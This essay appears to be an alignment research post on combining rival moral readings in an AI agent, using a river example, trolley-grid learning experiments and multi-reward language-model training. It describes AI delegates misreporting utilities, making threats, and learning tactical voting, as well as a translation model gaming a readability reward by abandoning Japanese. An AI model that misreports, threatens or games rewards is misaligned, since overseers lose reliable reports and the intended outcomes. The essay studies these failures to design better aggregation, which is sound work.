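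Suppose a delegate for each reading reports that reading's utilities, and the agent normalises and adds them. The dam is one of the options, and the readings have equal credence. If the fish delegate honestly reports that the dam would cost 1,000 fish, range and variance normalisation both select the filter. If the delegate instead reports a loss of 40 fish, the fish range shrinks from 1,100 to 140. Range normalisation then selects reeds over the filter by 0.86 to 0.43, as it did without the dam, and variance normalisation also selects reeds, by 2.15 to 1.08. As a result of the lie, the river gains 60 fish instead of losing 40.

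The lie is also safe, because the clarity delegate doesn't want the dam either, so the dam still has the lowest total under both rules. By understating its objection to the dam, the fish delegate stops using influence on an option that nobody would choose.

A different false report of scores can prevent a compromise. The table shows a case without the dam, in which the clarity reading has 51% credence. Scores are range-normalised from 0 to 1, with exaggerated clarity scores beside the honest ones.

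| Action | Clarity, honest | Clarity, exaggerated | Fish, honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.29 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Filter the water | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stock fish | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Plant reeds | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |

If both delegates are honest, reeds win with 0.71 to the filter's 0.51. If the clarity delegate exaggerates, reeds drop to 0.35 and the filter wins with 0.51. The fish delegate can't reverse this by exaggerating too, since it can add at most 0.49 to any action. A delegate with a bare majority of the credence can therefore decide the outcome alone by exaggerating, although the rule was supposed to give each reading a say in proportion to its credence.

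### What the theorems rule out

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, shows that this problem is general. If a voting rule doesn't use chance, at least three options can win, and voters may have any preferences, then either one voter decides every outcome or a voter sometimes has a reason to misreport. Gibbard's version covers any kind of ballot, including numerical scores, so it also applies to a normalised sum.

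In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong makes a similar claim about normalisations. If a normalisation never passes up a Pareto improvement and doesn't just follow one utility function, then in some situation a reading would do better with a false function in its place. The claim also covers normalisations that consider all the functions together, such as Nash bargaining and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The post doesn't include a proof.

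There are two ways around these results, and both have drawbacks. One is to restrict the delegates' preferences. If every reading is a blend of clarity and fish, the agent can order the delegates by the weight they put on clarity and choose the middle delegate's favourite among stocking, reeds and the filter. A delegate who misstates its weight either changes nothing or moves the choice away from what it wants. But if there are only the two pure readings and clarity has 51% credence, the middle delegate represents clarity and the agent runs the filter.

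The other way to discourage tactical voting is to use chance. Under the random dictator rule, a delegate's vote matters only if it is drawn, so the delegate has no reason to misstate its favourite. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* cites a 1977 result of Gibbard's that singles out this rule among those that use chance. The paper also explains why the rule is a poor one for an agent. If one theory scores three acts at 0, 99 and 100, and another scores them at 100, 99 and 0, the rule never picks the act that both score at 99. And if a theory with 0.1% credence ranks shutting down the internet forever as the best act, an agent that draws afresh at every step will eventually do it, with a 63% chance of doing so within a thousand draws.

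Variance normalisation has a more limited defence. Armstrong reports that Owen Cotton-Barratt showed it can resist strategic distortion when people report their utility functions without knowing what the others will be, though Armstrong admits he didn't fully understand the point. A commenter on *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* who had read Cotton-Barratt's proof was persuaded that variance normalisation is better than range normalisation.

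The idea can be reconstructed from the argument about small credences in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. Suppose a delegate's true function is *u*, it reports *v*, and it considers every possible margin in the others' totals equally likely. The chance that its report swings the choice from *b* to *a* is proportional to the reported gap, v(a) − v(b), and the benefit of the swing is the true gap, u(a) − u(b). Summed over all pairs of options, the expected benefit is proportional to the covariance of *v* and *u*, which measures how closely the two rise and fall together. If every report must have a variance of 1, the covariance is largest when *v* is *u* rescaled, so the delegate does best by telling the truth.

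Range normalisation only requires the scores to run from 0 to 1. The covariance is then largest when the delegate gives 1 to every option above its average and 0 to every option below it, so even an ignorant delegate should exaggerate.

The fish delegate's lie about the dam works under variance normalisation because it knows that the clarity delegate won't support the dam. If the fish delegate thought the others might, it would have to oppose the dam honestly, and the agent would run the filter.

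### Threatening to build it

A threat changes what happens if talks fail. Suppose the agent uses Nash bargaining with equal credences and falls back on the random dictator if negotiation fails. The clarity delegate would then filter and the fish delegate would stock, so the disagreement point is 3 points and 30 fish. Reeds improve on that by 3 points and 30 fish, and become the solution.

Now suppose the clarity delegate commits to building the dam if talks fail and it wins the coin toss. The disagreement point falls to −4 points and −450 fish. Measured from there, the filter's product of gains is 14 × 410 = 5,740 and the reeds' is 10 × 510 = 5,100, so the agent runs the filter. The clarity delegate gains 4 points by threatening something it doesn't want, and the river has 100 fewer fish than it would with reeds.

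Nash added threats to his theory in 1953. Each party first commits to what it will do if there is no agreement, and the ordinary bargaining solution then starts from the outcome these threats would produce together. Since that solution leaves no Pareto improvements, a threat that gets one party a better deal gets the other a worse one. Nash showed that there is always a pair of threats, possibly involving chance, where neither party would gain by changing its own.

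In the river example, the fish delegate's best threat is to stock fish, which it would do anyway. No action lowers clarity by more than 4 points, so it has nothing worse to threaten. The clarity delegate's best threat is the dam. An agent that used Nash's 1953 solution would run the filter because of the threat of a dam that neither reading favours, even if all its utilities were correct and no delegate had ever spoken.

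The threat works only if it is binding. After a breakdown, the clarity delegate would rather filter than build the dam, and a fish delegate who knew this would ignore the threat. But the clarity delegate can lie instead of committing itself. If it reports that the dam would add 11 points of clarity, the dam looks identical on paper to the dose of chlorine, and the agent runs the filter for the same reason as before. The lie does not risk getting the dam built, because the dam is worse for fish than disagreement.

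Bostrom wanted to keep tactics such as blackmail out of the moral parliament. A contributor to the LessWrong thread described another tactic, which two workshops had been unable to prevent. If an agent is designing its successor and the delegates vote on which value systems to include, a majority will vote to include only their own. Someone replied that the delegates could agree in advance not to support such proposals, but thought some would refuse to sign if they expected a chance to lock their opponents out first. The river agent could face this vote whenever it replaces its world model, because it then has to decide which readings to carry over.

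### Trolleys on a grid

Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman ran what seems to be the first test of these ideas with learning agents. An agent moves around a small grid while a trolley advances one cell at a time towards a group of *X* people, where *X* varies between 1 and 10 from episode to episode. If the agent is standing on a switch when the trolley reaches a fork, the trolley takes the other track. In some versions the agent can also push a large man into the trolley's path.

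Two theories judge the outcomes. The utilitarian theory counts all harm, while the deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes, and treats pushing someone as worse than diverting the trolley. Their scores in three of the problems were:

| Problem | Outcome | Utilitarian | Deontological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Trolley hits *X* people | −*X* | 0 |
| Classic | Agent diverts it into one person | −1 | −1 |
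| Double | Trolley hits *X* people | −*X* | 0 |
| Double | Agent diverts it into two people | −2 | −1 |
| Double | Agent pushes the man | −1 | −4 |
| Doomsday | As in the classic problem, plus a doomsday button | −300 for the button | −10 for the button |

Credences also varied between episodes, and the agent could observe them. This let the researchers map what a trained agent would do at 300 credences and 300 values of *X*.

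In their first method, Nash voting, each theory has its own neural network, which casts a vote of any size for or against each possible move at each step. Both networks start an episode with the same budget, and each vote uses up an amount equal to its absolute size. The program multiplies each network's votes by the credence in its theory, adds them up for each move, and makes the move with the highest total. If a network's votes exceed its remaining budget, the program scales them down to fit, and the network has nothing left for later steps. Each network learns by trial and error to get the best score for its own theory, so tactical voting can emerge without anyone programming it.

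In the classic trolley problem, the theory with more credence always determined the outcome, whether *X* was 2 or 10. Unused votes are worthless at the end of an episode, so both networks used all their votes on their preferred outcome, even when little was at stake. When Ecoffet and Lehman put two trolley problems in each episode without refilling the budget, the networks learned to save votes if the first problem had low stakes, which made the agent somewhat sensitive to *X*.

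Tactical voting also explains why the agents in the double problem did not agree to divert the trolley as a compromise. The network with more weight could always outvote the other, so it had no reason to support a second choice. The clarity delegate, with 51% credence, used the same tactic against reeds.

The networks failed to compromise partly because they could predict their opponents too well. Compromises appeared when the researchers trained each network to represent either of the two theories or a decoy that ranked diverting as worse than pushing, so that a network could no longer identify which opponent it faced.

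### From votes to variances

In the second method, variance voting, the program calculates the votes instead of letting the networks cast them. For each theory, it estimates the total future score that every move would bring, given how the combined agent will behave afterwards. It subtracts the average over the available moves, divides by the spread, multiplies by the theory's credence, and adds the results across theories. The spread is the square root of the variance averaged over the states the agent visits. This makes variance voting a broad normalisation, with units that stay the same when *X* changes.

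A simplified calculation shows how this restores sensitivity to stakes. Treat the classic problem as a single choice. Utilitarianism favours diverting by *X* − 1, which has a root mean square of about 5.2 if *X* is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 10. Deontology always opposes diverting by 1. With equal credences, the agent should divert when (*X* − 1)/5.2 exceeds 1, which happens when *X* is above about 6.2. The utilitarian credence needed to divert falls from 84% when *X* is 2 to 37% when *X* is 10. The trained agents showed the same pattern.

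The doomsday button had the same effect as the river's dam. Neither theory favours pressing it, but it raises the utilitarian variance much more than the deontological one. In the simplified calculation, the utilitarian credence needed at an *X* of 10 rises from 37% to 78%. The trained agents also did nothing in many cases where they had previously diverted the trolley. Nash voting, the tactical method, handled this irrelevant option better than the honest method did. It was unaffected, presumably because a network trained to win gains nothing by using votes against a button that its opponent will never press.

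The agent could delete any option that is worse than another on every theory before measuring the spread. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that this fails if the button does better on a third theory, even one with a tiny credence.

They also show how the two methods are related. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be a theory's estimate for move *a* in state *s*, and require every vote to have the form

V(s, a) = (Q(s, a) − β(s)) / α

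so that the network chooses only a zero β(s) for each state and a single unit α. Suppose there are *k* moves at each of *n* steps, a vote costs its square, and the budget is *nk*. Changing β(s) adds the same amount to every move and cannot affect the result, so the network sets it wherever the votes are cheapest, which is at the average of *Q* over the moves. It then makes α as small as the budget allows, because smaller units make larger votes. The whole budget is spent when

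α² = (1/n) Σₛ (1/k) Σₐ (Q(s, a) − β(s))²

which is the variance averaged over the steps. Variance normalisation is therefore what a self-interested voter would choose if it could choose only its units.

The derivation makes the strong simplifying assumption that votes don't change which states the agent visits. It also depends on the squared cost. With the absolute cost that most of the experiments used, the same steps would set β at the median and α at the average distance from it. Choosing a measure of spread therefore amounts to choosing a cost function for votes.

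Splitting a theory into versions is another way to gain votes when casting n votes uses n² of a theory's budget and credence determines that budget instead of the weight of the votes. With 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in deontology, utilitarianism wins by √0.6 = 0.77 votes to √0.4 = 0.63. If someone then divides deontology into two versions with 20% credence each, the two together have 2√0.2 = 0.89 votes, and deontology wins although nothing else has changed. This is why the study gave every theory the same budget and multiplied the votes by credence afterwards.

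A theory's honest estimates can also go wrong if they assume that the theory will control later moves. In another problem, the agent has to lie to a guard before it can push the man. Utilitarianism gives the lie no penalty and deontology gives it a small one. Q-learning, a standard learning method, estimated the value of lying as if utilitarianism would also control the next move. The agent often lied to the guard and then didn't push, which was worse under both theories than some other available plan. Basing the estimates on what the combined agent would actually do next avoided this.

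Even then, the units may never settle. In one constructed problem in the study, choosing either action changes the variances in favour of the other, so the agent switches back and forth forever.

Experiments this small can show that a tactic exists and that ordinary training finds it, but not how often it would matter in a realistic setting. Each result comes from one training run with hand-written scores. Nash voting was often unstable, and in those cases the researchers published the map they judged closest to the equilibrium. When they combined the double problem with two trolleys per episode, it was unclear whether any stable outcome existed. They did not test a threat-like tactic in which one theory creates high-stakes situations to make the other use up its votes.

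### Several rewards in one language model

Most later experiments that combine reward functions come from training language models. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has a model write several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Developers who want several qualities at once often add the raw rewards, then divide by the standard deviation of the total.

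Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved in *MO-GRPO* that adding rewards without first rescaling them gives more influence to those with a larger spread. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the training signal are 0.20 and 0.98. Dividing each reward by its own standard deviation before adding makes both correlations 0.71.

They tested this on translation, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. After training on the raw sum of the two rewards, a Llama model translating into Japanese learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. It paraphrased the source text in simple English instead, which scored 0.99 for readability. The table shows how often another language model preferred each trained model's translations to the original model's.

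| Model and target language | Raw sum | Normalised sum |
|---|---|---|
| Sarashina, Japanese | 66.0% | 76.8% |
| Qwen, Japanese | 53.0% | 88.8% |
| Llama, Japanese | 35.6% | 68.8% |
| Qwen, Chinese | 53.9% | 68.1% |
| Llama, Chinese | 33.2% | 71.7% |

These are large improvements, though they depend on accuracy and readability deserving roughly equal influence. A reward can also vary a lot just because it is noisy. In the paper's simplest test, an agent chose among 50 actions using three rewards whose noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. When trained on the raw sum, the agent mostly followed the noisiest reward, while the normalised version learned from all three.

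Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, found another problem with adding rewards before normalising them. Suppose a model writes two answers and each can pass or fail two tests. GRPO gives the pair the same training signals, −0.71 and 0.71, whether the better answer passes one more test than the other or two more. Normalising each reward separately doubles the signal when one answer passes both tests and the other passes neither. Compared with GRPO, this raised accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, by up to 6.3% for one model and 2.3% for another.

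Equal units did not guarantee that the weights had the effect the designers intended. If one reward was much easier to earn, the model often concentrated on it whatever its weight. Liu and colleagues got better results by giving the easy reward only when the hard one had reached a set level. In the river example, this would be like counting fish only once the water is clear enough, which is a different goal from either reading.

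Both methods recalculate the spread for each group of answers, so they are narrow normalisations. If two answers differ slightly on one reward and enormously on another, both rewards get equal weight. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) fixes each reward's average and standard deviation before training, using answers from the starting model, so the model cannot later shift the units by changing what it writes. *CorrGRPO* (2026) handles overlapping rewards by replacing the usual divisor with one based on how strongly the rewards correlate.

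Other projects multiply scores instead of adding them. *GTAlign* (2025) trains an assistant on the square root of the product of the user's welfare and the model's, partly because the product is zero if either side gets nothing. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes work from 2024 that learned a separate reward for each party and trained a single policy on their Nash product, their sum or the welfare of the worst-off party. An algorithm in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) applies Nash bargaining to each small change in the model. It looks for weights at which each reward's weight times its improvement from the combined change is about 1, so a reward that would improve little gets a large weight.

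The model in training behaves tactically by raising whichever of these rewards is easiest to raise, though none of the rewards has a delegate that could lie or threaten. An agent that reads its utilities directly could do something similar by looking for actions that satisfy the literal wording of one reading with little effort, while neglecting the other.

### Remedies

The moral parliament already relies on one false belief, since its delegates expect a lottery but the agent actually decides by counting their votes. In a footnote, Newberry and Ord suggest that a similar false belief could get around the incentive to misreport, because delegates who believe that the rule rewards honesty will be honest, whatever the rule really is.

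This is easy to stipulate for imaginary delegates, but a language model playing one may have been trained on text that describes the trick, and the deception would have to work again at every vote. The belief also has to be the right one, because delegates who expect a random dictator and cannot make deals will honestly name their favourites, which gives no information about reeds.

Keeping delegates ignorant of one another is more promising, and the experiment with unknown opponents offers some support. Suppose the dam is not an option and neither delegate knows anything about the other. Under range normalisation they still exaggerate, but now each gives a 1 to every option above its own average. The clarity delegate gives a 1 to the filter and reeds, and the fish delegate gives a 1 to stocking and reeds, so reeds win with the highest possible score. Both delegates overrate this compromise,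 which the informed clarity delegate had underrated.

But readings of one goal fit the same records and use the same world model, so a capable delegate could probably guess what its rivals want. Keeping delegates ignorant of each other's preferences doesn't help with the dam either, since the fish delegate is then honest about it, and that honesty leads to the filter.

Reading the utilities directly removes the delegates' chance to lie. A contributor to the thread proposed something close to this, replacing clever delegates with a fixed algorithm for accepting deals. It seems the natural choice for the river agent, because its readings are already written as functions and no delegate has to report them. The formula still has any faults that occur with honest inputs, including the dam's influence on normalised sums.

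Direct reading does not stop threats if the formula includes them, as Nash's 1953 solution does, so the agent also needs a disagreement point that no party can influence. It can use doing nothing, or each reading's true favourite if it looks that up instead of asking. With either disagreement point, the dam gives the clarity delegate no leverage, and reeds remain the solution.

Fixing the disagreement point is not enough, because delegates can still lie about the deals. Suppose the agent bargains from doing nothing, and the clarity delegate claims that reeds would add only 1 point instead of 6. Nash's rule then compensates that delegate by giving the filter a 24% chance. The true expected result is 7 points and about 36 fish, which is 1 point more and 24 fish fewer than if the delegate had been honest. If the fish delegate also claims that reeds would add only 10 fish, reeds no longer look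 worth choosing. The agent tosses a coin between the filter and stocking, for an expected 3 points and 30 fish, half of what the delegates would have got if both had been honest.

The two remedies therefore work best together, with utilities that the agent reads for itself and a fallback that nobody controls. But whoever writes the readings can still act tactically. If the angling club that paid for the work also supplied the fish reading, it could enter −40 for the dam from the start. The agent would struggle to detect this, because the river's records contain no dams.
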